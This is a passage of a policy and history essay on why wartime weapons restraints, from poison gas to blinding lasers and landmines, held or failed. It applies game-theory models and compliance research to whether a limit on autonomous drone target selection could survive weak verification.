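Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation, and good evidence supports it. Churchill announced in May 1942 that Britain would drop gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. A year later Hitler asked about tabun, a nerve agent that German chemists had discovered in 1936. Otto Ambros, an industrialist who helped produce it, told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had it too. Germany had a secret lead in the deadliest chemical weapons but held back partly because it didn't know what the Allies had, which suggests that secrecy can sometimes help preserve a restraint.

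Britain and Germany dreaded bombing as well as gas, but they bombed each other anyway. They held back from gas partly because its first use would have crossed an obvious line, whereas bombing spread from docks to factories to whole cities, with an excuse for each step. Even that line was fragile. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, meant for retaliation if Germany used gas first. The gas killed more than 80 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians. The Allies covered up the release, partly because Germany might have taken the cargo as a sign that they were about to use gas.

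Many generals also doubted that gas was worth using. The German army of 1940 advanced so fast that it would have had to cross ground it had just contaminated, and it depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. Few armies had trained or equipped their troops to fight with gas for long. In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded assessment of gas attacks on Germany. They advised that gas wouldn't be decisive and that Germany would retaliate, and he grumbled that he couldn't take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". But Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops landing on D-Day, later wrote that even a little gas on Omaha Beach might have lost them their foothold.

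Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the simple explanations for the restraint on gas. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, first published in 1995, he asks why gas, out of countless new weapons, became the one that carries a moral stigma. In a later essay for the American Legion, *The World's Red Line*, he attributes the stigma to campaigners who won legal bans by raising fears for civilians, a growing tradition of not using gas, lucky timing and power politics. He starts the story in 1899, as he does in BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*. On this view, the 1899 declaration mattered even though it failed to prevent the gas attack at Ypres, because it set gas apart from other weapons before armies had any, and the drafters of the 1925 Geneva Protocol could return to it.

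An episode from 1940 helps to weigh stigma against the other explanations. In June, when Britain expected an invasion, the head of the army, John Dill, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops as they landed, even if Germany had not used gas first. One of his own staff objected that people might begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill liked the plan, and the air force got aircraft ready, but Germany never invaded. A government that was proud of keeping its word had prepared within weeks to break the rule against using gas first when it feared for the country's survival. That supports Hoskins, who expects states facing an existential threat to use whatever means they have.

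The Pacific war is better evidence that stigma restrained the use of gas. By 1945 Japan could hardly retaliate against the United States, though it could still have gassed Chinese troops, so fear of retaliation wasn't entirely absent. The United States held large stocks of gas and had never ratified the Geneva Protocol. Gas would have been effective against Japanese soldiers in the caves of Iwo Jima, where nearly 7,000 Americans died. But Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use it first, and he kept the promise. After his death the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, raised the idea again, and the war ended before anyone had to decide.

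Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, and stigma strengthened the deterrent. Officers who found gas disreputable gave it little money or training, so it looked less useful when war came.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928. In December 1935, two months after invading Ethiopia, it began dropping mustard gas bombs, and its aircraft later sprayed the gas over villages and soldiers, many of them barefoot. Ethiopia had no gas and almost no air force. Italy sometimes denied the attacks and sometimes called them a reprisal for atrocities against its airmen. It faced almost no further penalty for using gas. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions over the invasion, but these left out oil, and Britain and France wanted Mussolini's help against Hitler.

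Japan had signed but not ratified the protocol. Its army used irritant gases widely in China from 1937, and later mustard gas and lewisite, which blister the skin and lungs. In October 1941 it used them to stop a Chinese attack on Yichang. The army ordered units to conceal the more lethal gases from foreigners. Roosevelt warned in June 1942 that the United States would retaliate if Japan kept using gas. Japan never used gas on any scale against American troops, who were a far more dangerous enemy.

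The same army therefore used gas against an enemy that couldn't retaliate in kind and withheld it from one that could. Stigma alone does not easily explain this, since Italy and Japan were both embarrassed enough to hide or deny their use of gas, but not enough to stop. In the 1980s Iraq gassed Iranian troops, who had little means of retaliating in kind, and its own Kurdish population, who had none.

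Russia and Ukraine can both build drones that choose their own targets, so each could retaliate if the other used them, as Britain and Germany could have done with poison gas in the Second World War. Ethiopia had no such means when Italy attacked it with mustard gas in 1935–36. But the first use of these drones would be harder to detect than the first use of mustard gas, because soldiers under attack may not be able to tell whether the drone or a human operator chose the target.

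### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 replaced the promise not to use chemical weapons first with a ban on having them at all. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. States may own tear gas because police forces use it, but they may not use it as a method of warfare, so the same type of grenade can be lawful in policing and unlawful in war.

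The OPCW has reported three times that samples from the front in Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas. For the first report, OPCW (2024), two laboratories separately found CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench. The second, OPCW (2025), covered grenades collected from dugouts, and soil and plants from where they had landed. The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Found Banned CS Agent in Ukraine-Supplied Samples* (2025) dates those incidents to three days in October 2024, near the villages of Mariivka and Illinka. The third, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), followed in June. Its seven positive samples included the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

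These findings establish what the grenades contained but not who dropped them. Ukraine supplied the samples, each side accuses the other, and the first report didn't name Russia, as the Kyiv Independent pointed out. Other evidence implicates Russia. According to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*, a Russian battalion commander claimed in May 2023 to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers. The United States imposed sanctions in 2024 after concluding that Russia had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Ukraine had counted more than 12,500 incidents by early 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. That is over eight a day since the full-scale invasion began, and the OPCW has tested material from only a handful. Russian use looks very likely, but its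 scale is uncertain.

CS gas rarely kills anyone, but it can drive soldiers out of a dugout and into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them. The army being gassed has little reason to respond with nerve agents, and Ukraine, which depends on Western governments for weapons, would lose a great deal if it did. Neither side is known to have used nerve agents. The ban on chemical weapons has failed for the mildest agents, which states may lawfully own but may not use as a method of warfare. A limit on machine target selection would likewise apply to weapons that states may lawfully own, and all of its rules would concern how they are used.

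### The ban on blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, an account of the Red Cross's part in the negotiations. By September 1995 at least eight countries were researching the weapons, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States, but nobody was mass-producing them. Ratnasabapathy (1995) describes one of the first known victims, an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who was blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker while looking through a rangefinder.

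The United States had the most to give up. Its military lawyers thought it legal to blind enemy soldiers on purpose, and Human Rights Watch found several laser weapons in US programmes, including one for which the Marines had an approved requirement. The Pentagon then reviewed its policy, and that autumn in Vienna the United States joined 43 other countries in approving a ban on blinding lasers. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a stunning reversal but said it had loopholes. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser around the same time.

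The ban covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, and states may not transfer them to anyone. Lasers that measure distance or disable cameras remain legal, even if they sometimes blind a person. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, notes that states may still produce the banned weapons, and the Federation of American Scientists says the agreement has no provisions for verification. Because the rule depends on the designer's intent and goes unchecked, it is an obvious precedent for a limit on autonomy, and Human Rights Watch has used the ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons in advance.

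There is no good evidence that any army has set out to blind enemy soldiers on a large scale since 1995. The simplest explanation is that armies had little need to. SIPRI called the weapon's military utility limited. A soldier who can see well enough to aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot them, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. Armies that want to stop a driver at a checkpoint can buy a laser that dazzles for a few seconds. As cameras have taken over from eyes on the battlefield, the lasers armies want most are those used against cameras, which are lawful.

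The weapon had some value, however. The United States had its own programmes, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale. The company reportedly made only about 20 before production stopped some five years later. The ban came before either country had trained units, built up stocks or written the weapon into its plans, so both could give it up easily. Scharre and Lamberth's advice to ban a weapon before an army depends on it seems right here.

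So the rule probably ended a few programmes that armies didn't value much. No government has yet had to choose between breaking it and losing ground in a war. A limit on machine target selection would start from a worse position, because it would come after the combat tests in Ukraine.

### Five countries leave the mine ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or touches a tripwire. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer such mines "under any circumstances". Campaigners and a group of small and medium-sized states negotiated it outside the usual UN talks, where any government could block agreement. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Even so, Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

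No member had left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines until 2025. Five then left within a year, and Ukraine declared the treaty suspended. Lithuania had already left the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

| Country | Treaty | Notice given | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
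| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Ukraine (suspension) | Anti-personnel mines | July 2025 | Other members deny that it has |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states announced in March 2025 that they intended to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), they said that military threats to NATO's eastern members had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, acknowledged that his country faced no immediate military threat. In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, he cited Finland's long border with Russia, which is not a party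 to the treaty, and the way Russia was fighting in Ukraine.

Finland had joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a report by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes the change partly to politics in Finland and the United States and to Finland's population and economy, but above all to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics drawn from the war in Ukraine. Finnish planners came to think that mines worked better than they had believed, which made complying with the ban a greater military disadvantage.

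Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that Finland plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production only from 2028. Poland wants to put mines along its eastern border and perhaps export some to Ukraine, according to Common Dreams.

Lithuania gave similar reasons for leaving the cluster munitions treaty. Russia uses the weapons and never accepted the ban, and Lithuanian officials argued that a small army needs a way to stop a large force spread over a wide area. Other members of the treaty expressed regret. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland was considering leaving the treaty too, according to Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, although Poland had never joined it.

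Members of the mine treaty disagreed about how strongly to protest other states' withdrawals. At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, some acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others denied that any military benefit could outweigh the harm to civilians. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that they settled on expressing "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

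### Ukraine's suspension and the clause against leaving in wartime

Ukraine joined the anti-personnel mine ban treaty in 2006. In July 2025 its parliament voted, with 299 members in favour, to suspend its participation until Russia's aggression ends, according to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*. President Zelensky said that Russia had never accepted the ban and that Ukraine needed "at least parity", according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*. He was objecting to a limit that only one side kept, though Russia had never promised to keep it.

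Ukraine chose to suspend the treaty because a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. Finland was at peace when its notice period ended on 10 January 2026, so its withdrawal took effect. If Russia had attacked Finland in December 2025 and the two were still at war on that date, Finland would have stayed bound until the war ended.

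The drafters wanted to stop states from dropping the rule when it mattered most. But the clause also gives a worried government a reason to leave while it still can, and all five departing countries left in peacetime. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, wonders in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) whether such clauses will discourage states from joining treaties that they couldn't leave once an enemy had the advantage.

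The mine treaty doesn't mention suspension, so Ukraine relied on the general law of treaties, which sometimes releases a state after a "fundamental change of circumstances". It argued that it had joined trusting in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that the states that agreed a treaty about weapons of war plainly foresaw war, and that the doctrine doesn't cover the outbreak of hostilities. Kolb finds Ukraine's argument more plausible than Human Rights Watch does, since nobody may have foreseen a war in which the two sides were bound by such different rules. He also notes that no international tribunal has accepted such a plea since the modern rules came into force, and that even a sound plea wouldn't have let Ukraine suspend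 the treaty immediately by its own announcement.

According to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, the states that formally objected included Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia. The December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine didn't attend, declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine continued anyway. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mines* accuses it of using, producing and stockpiling mines, and calls this the most serious violation in the treaty's history, but adds that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. As of August 2026, Ukraine had not given formal notice of withdrawal. In November, ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) counted 162 countries bound by the treaty, a total that still includes Ukraine.

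Ukrainian soldiers may have been breaking the mine ban for as long as three years before their government declared it suspended. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) recalls the allegation that Ukrainian forces used PFM mines, a small type that rockets can scatter, in 2022. Ukraine promised in 2023 to investigate but has published no findings. There are also signs of Ukrainian mine use from 2024, some of them in Ukrainian units' own social media posts.

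### Which restraints lasted

| Restraint | Value of the weapon to the side tempted | Could the other side reply in kind? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1915 | Seemed high | Only after months | Broken |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Uncertain | Yes | Kept |
| Gas in Ethiopia and China | High | No | Broken |
| Tear gas in Ukraine | Moderate | Yes, with little to gain | Broken |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes | Kept so far |
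| Mines, for Russia's neighbours | High | Russia already uses them | Five left, Ukraine suspended |

The restraints that lasted covered weapons that armies could do without, or whose use would bring a prompt and painful reply. Restraints failed where the enemy couldn't reply or was already using the weapon. If the enemy is already using it, a government gains no reciprocity by holding back, so it has to value the rule for other reasons, such as the safety of its own civilians after the war. Inspection doesn't explain which restraints lasted. Those on gas in 1939 and on blinding lasers now held without it, while the ban on tear gas in war failed even though it belongs to a treaty with a permanent inspectorate.

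The mine treaty still has 162 members, but this is weaker evidence of its durability than it seems, because most of them aren't preparing to fight a neighbour that uses mines. The five that left all believed they had to prepare for such a war. Other countries near Russia stayed in, however, including Norway, which borders Russia and was one of the states that objected to Ukraine's suspension.

The bans on gas and lasers also had the advantage of being simple. Mustard gas, for example, was prohibited in any amount. The law drew a finer distinction for tear gas, which police could use but soldiers could not use in combat, and soldiers violated it. A limit on machine target selection would also depend on a fine distinction.

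How states dropped these rules also matters. Finland told every other member of the mine ban treaty that it was withdrawing and why, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Critics could call this a mistake but not a fraud. Openness even had a military advantage, since a minefield deters an invader only if the invader expects one. Italy and Japan instead denied or concealed their gas attacks, which let them keep whatever credit their promise not to use gas still brought, although their victims' burns were evidence of the attacks.

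A country that wanted to abandon a limit on machine target selection would have less reason to withdraw openly, as Finland did from the mine ban. Buying a million mines takes contracts, a budget and a factory, and a parliament is likely to notice. Changing a drone's software takes none of these, so a future autonomy treaty could keep all its members long after some had stopped complying, whatever the terms of its withdrawal clause.

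## Whether restraint can last when neither side can see the other's compliance

Fear of retaliation helped keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War, but a gas attack is much easier to notice than a drone that chose its own target. Reciprocity can work even if each side misses many of the other's breaches. How many they can miss depends on how much a side gains by cheating and how much it cares about the future.

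### How much detection is enough

A simple model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows how the gain from cheating, the chance of detection and the later losses affect whether restraint lasts. The numbers in it are only illustrative. Two armies have agreed that a person must choose every target, and each decides every month whether to comply. An army that secretly cheats gains extra fighting power worth *g* that month. Its enemy finds out with probability *p*, in which case both armies abandon the limit for good, and each is worse off by *L* in every later month than if both had kept it. Each army values next month at only δ (delta) times as much as this month, the month after that at δ², and so on.

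A month of cheating gains *g*. Its expected cost is the chance of discovery multiplied by all the later losses:

p × (δL + δ²L + δ³L + …) = pδL / (1 − δ)

An army therefore does best to comply if

g ≤ pδL / (1 − δ)

This condition is the same whether an army plans to cheat for a month or a year, because an army that isn't caught one month faces the same choice the next.

If g = 3, L = 1 and δ = 0.9, the later losses add up to 9, so the expected loss from cheating is 9p and the chance of detection, p, has to be at least one third. The limit can therefore hold even if two in every three months of cheating go unnoticed. If δ is 0.6 instead, the later losses add up to only 1.5, which is less than the gain of 3, so the army would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

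δ can be interpreted as the chance that the war will still be going on in a month, with this army still in it. At 0.9 the army expects about ten months of fighting, and at 0.6 only two and a half. Retaliation in the summer is little threat to a government that expects to collapse by spring, or to an army on the verge of victory.

| Gain from cheating (g), with L = 1 | Detection needed if δ = 0.9 | Detection needed if δ = 0.6 |
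|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | No rate is enough |
| 6 | 67% | No rate is enough |
| 10 | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

Each army's jamming raises *g* for the other and so gives it a reason to cheat. If *g* = 3 represents the 30 attacks a day that the law-abiding army lost to jamming in the earlier example, then fibre-optic cable or relays that save 20 of those attacks lower *g* to 1. An 11% chance of detection would then be enough to make the patient army comply, and a 67% chance would be enough for even the desperate one.

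Heavy jamming on both sides might raise *L* too, since each army would suffer more from the other's autonomous drones, and whether the limit holds depends on the ratio of *g* to *L*. The limit is most fragile when one army faces much heavier jamming than its enemy does. *L* can also be zero or negative. A country short of pilots might expect to do better in a war where both sides' drones choose their own targets, and then the threat of such a war wouldn't deter it.

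Even when the condition holds, the armies may not show restraint. If each expects the other to cheat, neither gains by complying alone, so mutual cheating is also stable. Baker (2023) adds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weak verification tempts states to cheat before the other side does. Whether the armies comply or cheat depends on what they expect of each other. In his draft book *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, the political scientist James Morrow (2009) argues that treaties matter mainly because they create such shared expectations before a war starts.

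### False alarms

So far nobody in the model has made a false accusation. That is unrealistic for drones, because a lawful strike completed by terminal guidance can look like a breach. Let *f* be the chance, in any month, that an army wrongly concludes that its honest enemy has cheated. Complying is now worth less, because the limit may collapse anyway, and cheating adds less to the risk of an alarm. The condition becomes

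g ≤ (p − f)δL / (1 − δ + δf)

With g = 3, L = 1 and δ = 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 5% a month raises the necessary detection rate from 33% to 53%. A false-alarm rate of 10% raises it to 73%, and above about 17% no detection rate is enough. At 5%, two armies that both complied would have a 54% chance of keeping the limit for a year.

An army could respond to an apparent breach by suspending the limit for six months instead of abandoning it, so that one mistake wouldn't end the limit. But lighter retaliation deters less. With no false alarms, the detection rate needed to deter breaches would rise from 33% to 71%. Morrow describes the same dilemma. A strong response can start a spiral that neither side wants, but a government may make no effort to control its soldiers if their violations bring no response.

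An army may also detect a real breach that the enemy's government never ordered. If an engineer in one brigade removes the approval step from the brigade's drones, the other side sees the same strikes it would see if the government had ordered the change. Retaliation can still help if it pushes the government to discipline the brigade, but it can also persuade the government that the limit already no longer holds.

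### What each army can learn about the other

The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, according to Baker, although weaker ones repeatedly missed secret facilities. Nuclear inspectors can measure material and count missiles in peacetime, with the consent of the state being inspected. An army that wants to know whether a person or software chose an enemy drone's target has to rely on the evidence it can collect during the war.

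Wreckage is most useful when it has neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable, as with the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia, because then no pilot was steering the drone at the end. If the drone had a working radio, its wreckage can't show whether anyone approved the attack. Technicians who break the encryption may find that the software can attack without approval, but they still have to establish that this function was switched on during the flight. An army that expects the enemy to capture its drones can program them to erase the setting after launch.

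Intercepted signals are also weak evidence of whether a person approved a strike. A listener can record when a drone sends video and when commands reach it, but encryption hides what the commands mean. A burst of data just before the strike might be an approval, a steering correction or a routine signal that keeps the link open. Radio silence is ambiguous too. The drone may have chosen its own target, but it may also have been using terminal guidance to home in on a target an operator chose, or receiving commands through a fibre-optic cable (which leaves a strand of glass behind).

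An enemy might learn more from many strikes than from any single one. Suppose that 30% of a law-abiding army's strikes end with a dead link, and that 90% of strikes on machine-chosen targets do. If the army begins to cheat by letting machines choose the target in one strike out of 20, the share of its strikes that end with a dead link rises from 30% to 33%. An enemy that recorded the radio traffic around roughly 900 strikes could distinguish that rise from chance. But it couldn't tell whether the cause was cheating or a delivery of new terminal guidance modules, which would produce the same rise.

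The drones' behaviour might be a better clue. Drones that dive within a fraction of a second of an object coming into view, or that all attack the same kind of burnt-out wreck, are probably choosing targets without human approval. But a tired pilot who approves every target the software suggests would also attack a lot of wrecks.

The best direct record of a person's decision is the drone operator's log, which could store the picture the operator saw and the time of the approval. The army that keeps the log could alter it after an embarrassing strike. To rule this out, it could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed it. Months later, when the logs no longer gave away current operations, inspectors could check them against the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had changed the logs after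 the fingerprint was published, but not that they were true, because software can record a button press that no soldier made.

Armies have also had trouble checking how an enemy treats prisoners of war. Early in 1942 Japan, which had never ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners, announced that it would apply the convention with any necessary changes, but its treatment of prisoners fell far below that standard. Morrow notes that the United States and its allies couldn't check the promise directly because the camps were behind enemy lines. In Germany, by contrast, Red Cross delegates visited camps that held British and American prisoners, so each side had some independent information about its own men. A neutral body could provide similar information by reading drone logs, but it would have no witnesses to question in the way that camp visitors could question prisoners.

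The remaining way to detect a breach is through people who know about it. Scharre and Lamberth count national intelligence as a possible substitute for formal inspections, and for autonomy this probably means informants, defectors and prisoners more than satellites. If each person who knows about a breach has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given month, independently of the others, a secret shared by 20 people has a 2% chance of coming out that month. With about 400 people, the chance is one third, which is the detection rate that the patient army in the model needs. A few trials by a special unit could stay hidden for years, while a change across a whole drone force would be much harder to conceal. Intelligence would therefore protect a limit better against large breaches than against small ones, which also bring less advantage.

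The two best-dated cases suggest that detection times can vary widely. Ukraine's test near Chasiv Yar stayed out of the news for about two years, while Ukrainian officials knew about the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia within about two months of the first tests there. Neither case is a proper measure of *p*, because Russian intelligence may have known about the Ukrainian test long before journalists did, and trials that are still secret can't be counted.

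### How states have behaved when they could see more

Research on earlier wars supports the idea of reciprocity, but almost all of it concerns breaches that left visible evidence, such as bodies, sunken ships or ruined cities. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that each side's conduct depends more strongly on the other's when both have ratified the relevant treaty.

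According to the 2009 draft, Morrow and a team of researchers studied the wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and scored how each country treated each of its enemies on subjects such as prisoners, bombing and gas. The scores reflected how serious the violations were and how often they happened. Of 947 cases, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% essentially none. The two sides usually behaved alike. Their scores matched on this four-level scale in 54% of cases and differed by more than one level in only 7%.

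Two armies can also behave alike because they are fighting the same brutal war. Morrow uses statistical methods to separate this from reciprocity, and the timing of violations also helps distinguish the two. Once one side first broke the rules on a subject, the other had almost a five in six chance of doing so within five days. The draft acknowledges that these violations may not all have been deliberate reprisals. A secret change to a drone's software couldn't provoke such a quick response, because the enemy wouldn't know about it.

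Compliance was best on gas and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow explains this by how easily individual soldiers can break each rule. A soldier can use poison gas only if commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. The other side can't tell violations by individuals from policy, which makes reciprocity work less well. If only the defence ministry could release the software for machine target selection, a breach would resemble the use of gas. But Ukraine has hundreds of suppliers, and units choose their own drones from an online shop, so a limit on machine target selection would be closer to the rules on treating civilians.

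The good compliance record for gas is partly due to how Morrow collected the data. Where specialist histories of chemical warfare mentioned no use by a country, the team recorded full compliance. That is reasonable for gas, which historians have investigated thoroughly, but if breaches were invisible, the same method would record full compliance whatever the armies did.

According to the draft, a country that broke one rule more than expected tended to break others too. An army that cannot check whether its enemy is obeying limits on autonomy could therefore estimate this from the enemy's conduct on rules whose violations are visible. Ukraine, for example, would doubt a Russian promise to limit autonomy because of its experience with tear gas. But states showed little sign of retaliating for a violation on one subject by breaking a rule on another. If that pattern continued, an army caught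 cheating on autonomy would mostly risk autonomous attacks in return, which would keep *L* small.

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than countries that hadn't. This was true of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had joined. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, long wars, campaigns against guerrillas and wars for expansive aims.

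Their result conflicts with Morrow's less than it first seems to. They studied the killing of civilians, where Morrow finds the worst compliance, while his conclusion about treaties combines many subjects. He also finds that legal obligation has little effect on its own. In his raw figures, full compliance was only slightly more common where both sides had ratified the treaty (42%) than elsewhere (39%). The stronger effect on reciprocity appears only after he adjusts for other differences between the cases.

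States also choose which treaties to join, which makes both studies hard to interpret. If governments that intend to behave well join more readily, members will have better records even if the treaties change nothing. Morrow regards this as part of how treaties work, because other states learn what to expect from a state that refuses to join. The same bias should have made the conventions look effective in the study by Valentino, Huth and Croco, so their failure to find any benefit is striking. But states may write rules for the conduct that tempts them most, which would make treaties look less effective than they are. Researchers also cannot count the violations that a threat of retaliation prevented.

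*Order within anarchy*, the published version of Morrow's book, repeats his main findings on reciprocity, ratification and the timing of violations. It comes from the same research, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Whether desperate states cheat

In the model, a side losing hope should be the most likely to cheat. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, found a similar pattern in wars between 1816 and 2003. Governments targeted civilians when a long war of attrition made them desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives, or when they wanted to conquer and annex territory. His detailed example of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which aimed to starve the enemy. According to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), the dataset covers 100 wars and includes a yes-or-no judgement on whether each government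 targeted civilians directly. The blog calls his methods "not uncontroversial", and judging intent from secondary histories leaves room for argument.

Morrow finds that first violations usually come early. A country had about a 15% chance of breaking a given rule within the first month of a war and a little over 40% within a year, so the monthly risk fell steeply. Serious violations of the rules on a given subject began more than a year into a war in only nine cases. The two sides were roughly level on the battlefield in five of them. The clearest example of a side trying to stave off defeat was Iraq's use of gas against Iran.

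Both findings can be right, because Morrow dates the first violation, even a minor one, whereas Downes asks when a government adopts a policy of attacking civilians. A country might mistreat some prisoners in the first week and start bombing cities in the third year.

The average risk across many countries can also fall without any one country becoming less tempted to break the rule. Suppose half of all governments have a 20% chance of breaking a rule in any month and the other half a 1% chance, and that these chances never change. The average risk is 10.5% in the first month. After a year most of the higher-risk governments have broken the rule, so the average among those still complying has fallen to about 2.4%, even though no government has become more restrained.

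Downes's conditions describe the war in Ukraine better than Morrow's typical case does. Russia is fighting a war of attrition and has annexed territory. The full-scale invasion had gone on for more than 1,700 days by December 2026, while the median war in Morrow's data lasted 237. Drones that choose targets also weren't ready at the start. If states grab an advantage as soon as they can, as Morrow argues, a limit on autonomy is most at risk when the software begins to work well, which may be years into a war.

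The studies also bear on the complaint that an unverifiable limit binds only scrupulous governments. Morrow found that democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to comply with it. But Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that in wars of attrition democracies killed about as many civilians as autocracies did, and perhaps more. In recent wars, such as the 1991 Gulf War, democracies didn't set out to kill civilians. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes attributes this to quick victories over much weaker enemies, and he is unsure that the restraint would last against a stronger one. A democratic government may well start a war with more scruples than its enemy, but those scruples don't reliably predict how it will behave in the fourth year.

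### Restraint that doesn't depend on the enemy

Jeffrey Legro, another American political scientist, argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that a military service's culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight, explains restraint better than the strength of the rules does. He compares how Britain and Germany treated submarine warfare, the bombing of cities and gas in the Second World War. The submarine rule was the most precise and had wide formal acceptance, yet it collapsed while the restraint on gas held. The German navy saw the submarine as a weapon against trade and pressed to use it that way, and Britain's air force had built itself around strategic bombing, but neither country's army had much interest in gas.

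Legro's account covers only two countries and three weapons in one war, which is too little to prove a general theory, and all three cases are famous partly because they turned out so differently. A historian who knows the outcome may also interpret a military's culture to fit it. The account still helps explain how restraint could last where reciprocity can't sustain it, because an army that prefers to have people choose targets will keep doing so whether or not it can see what the enemy does.

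An army can encourage that preference through training, and it can observe its own soldiers much more easily than the enemy's. Morrow quotes Ricardo Sanchez, an American general, who recalled a former commander's view that about 10% of soldiers could become criminals without training, discipline and leadership. An American commander in Baquba, Iraq, limited even non-lethal force against civilians, partly because he feared that his men would get out of control, a reason that didn't depend on how the insurgents behaved.

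Law and procurement can have a similar effect. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break international law. A defence ministry can also refuse to buy drones that lack an approval step, and can require them to run only software with the ministry's digital signature, so that a brigade can't remove the step on its own. In Morrow's model of military discipline, an army deters violations if its soldiers are easy to monitor, but does better to ignore violations if monitoring is hard. Automatic logs would make monitoring easy, so they would help an army deter violations even if no foreigner read them.

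In the repeated game, these measures add a penalty for cheating, *c*, which a government or commander incurs whether or not the enemy finds out. This might be prosecutions, resignations or a fight with the ministry's own lawyers. The condition for compliance becomes g − c ≤ pδL / (1 − δ). For the desperate army with a δ of 0.6 and a 50% chance of detection, fear of retaliation offsets only 0.75 of the gain of 3. Domestic penalties would have to offset the other 2.25. If *c* is at least as large as *g*, the army complies even if the enemy cannot detect cheating.

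The enemy can't see restraint like this, so it has no reason to return it. Such restraint also depends on officers who can still control their troops. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that a government with weak armed forces has less control over its soldiers, who also become more desperate. That study concerns internal conflicts, but an army that has lost many experienced officers in a long war between states could have the same problem.

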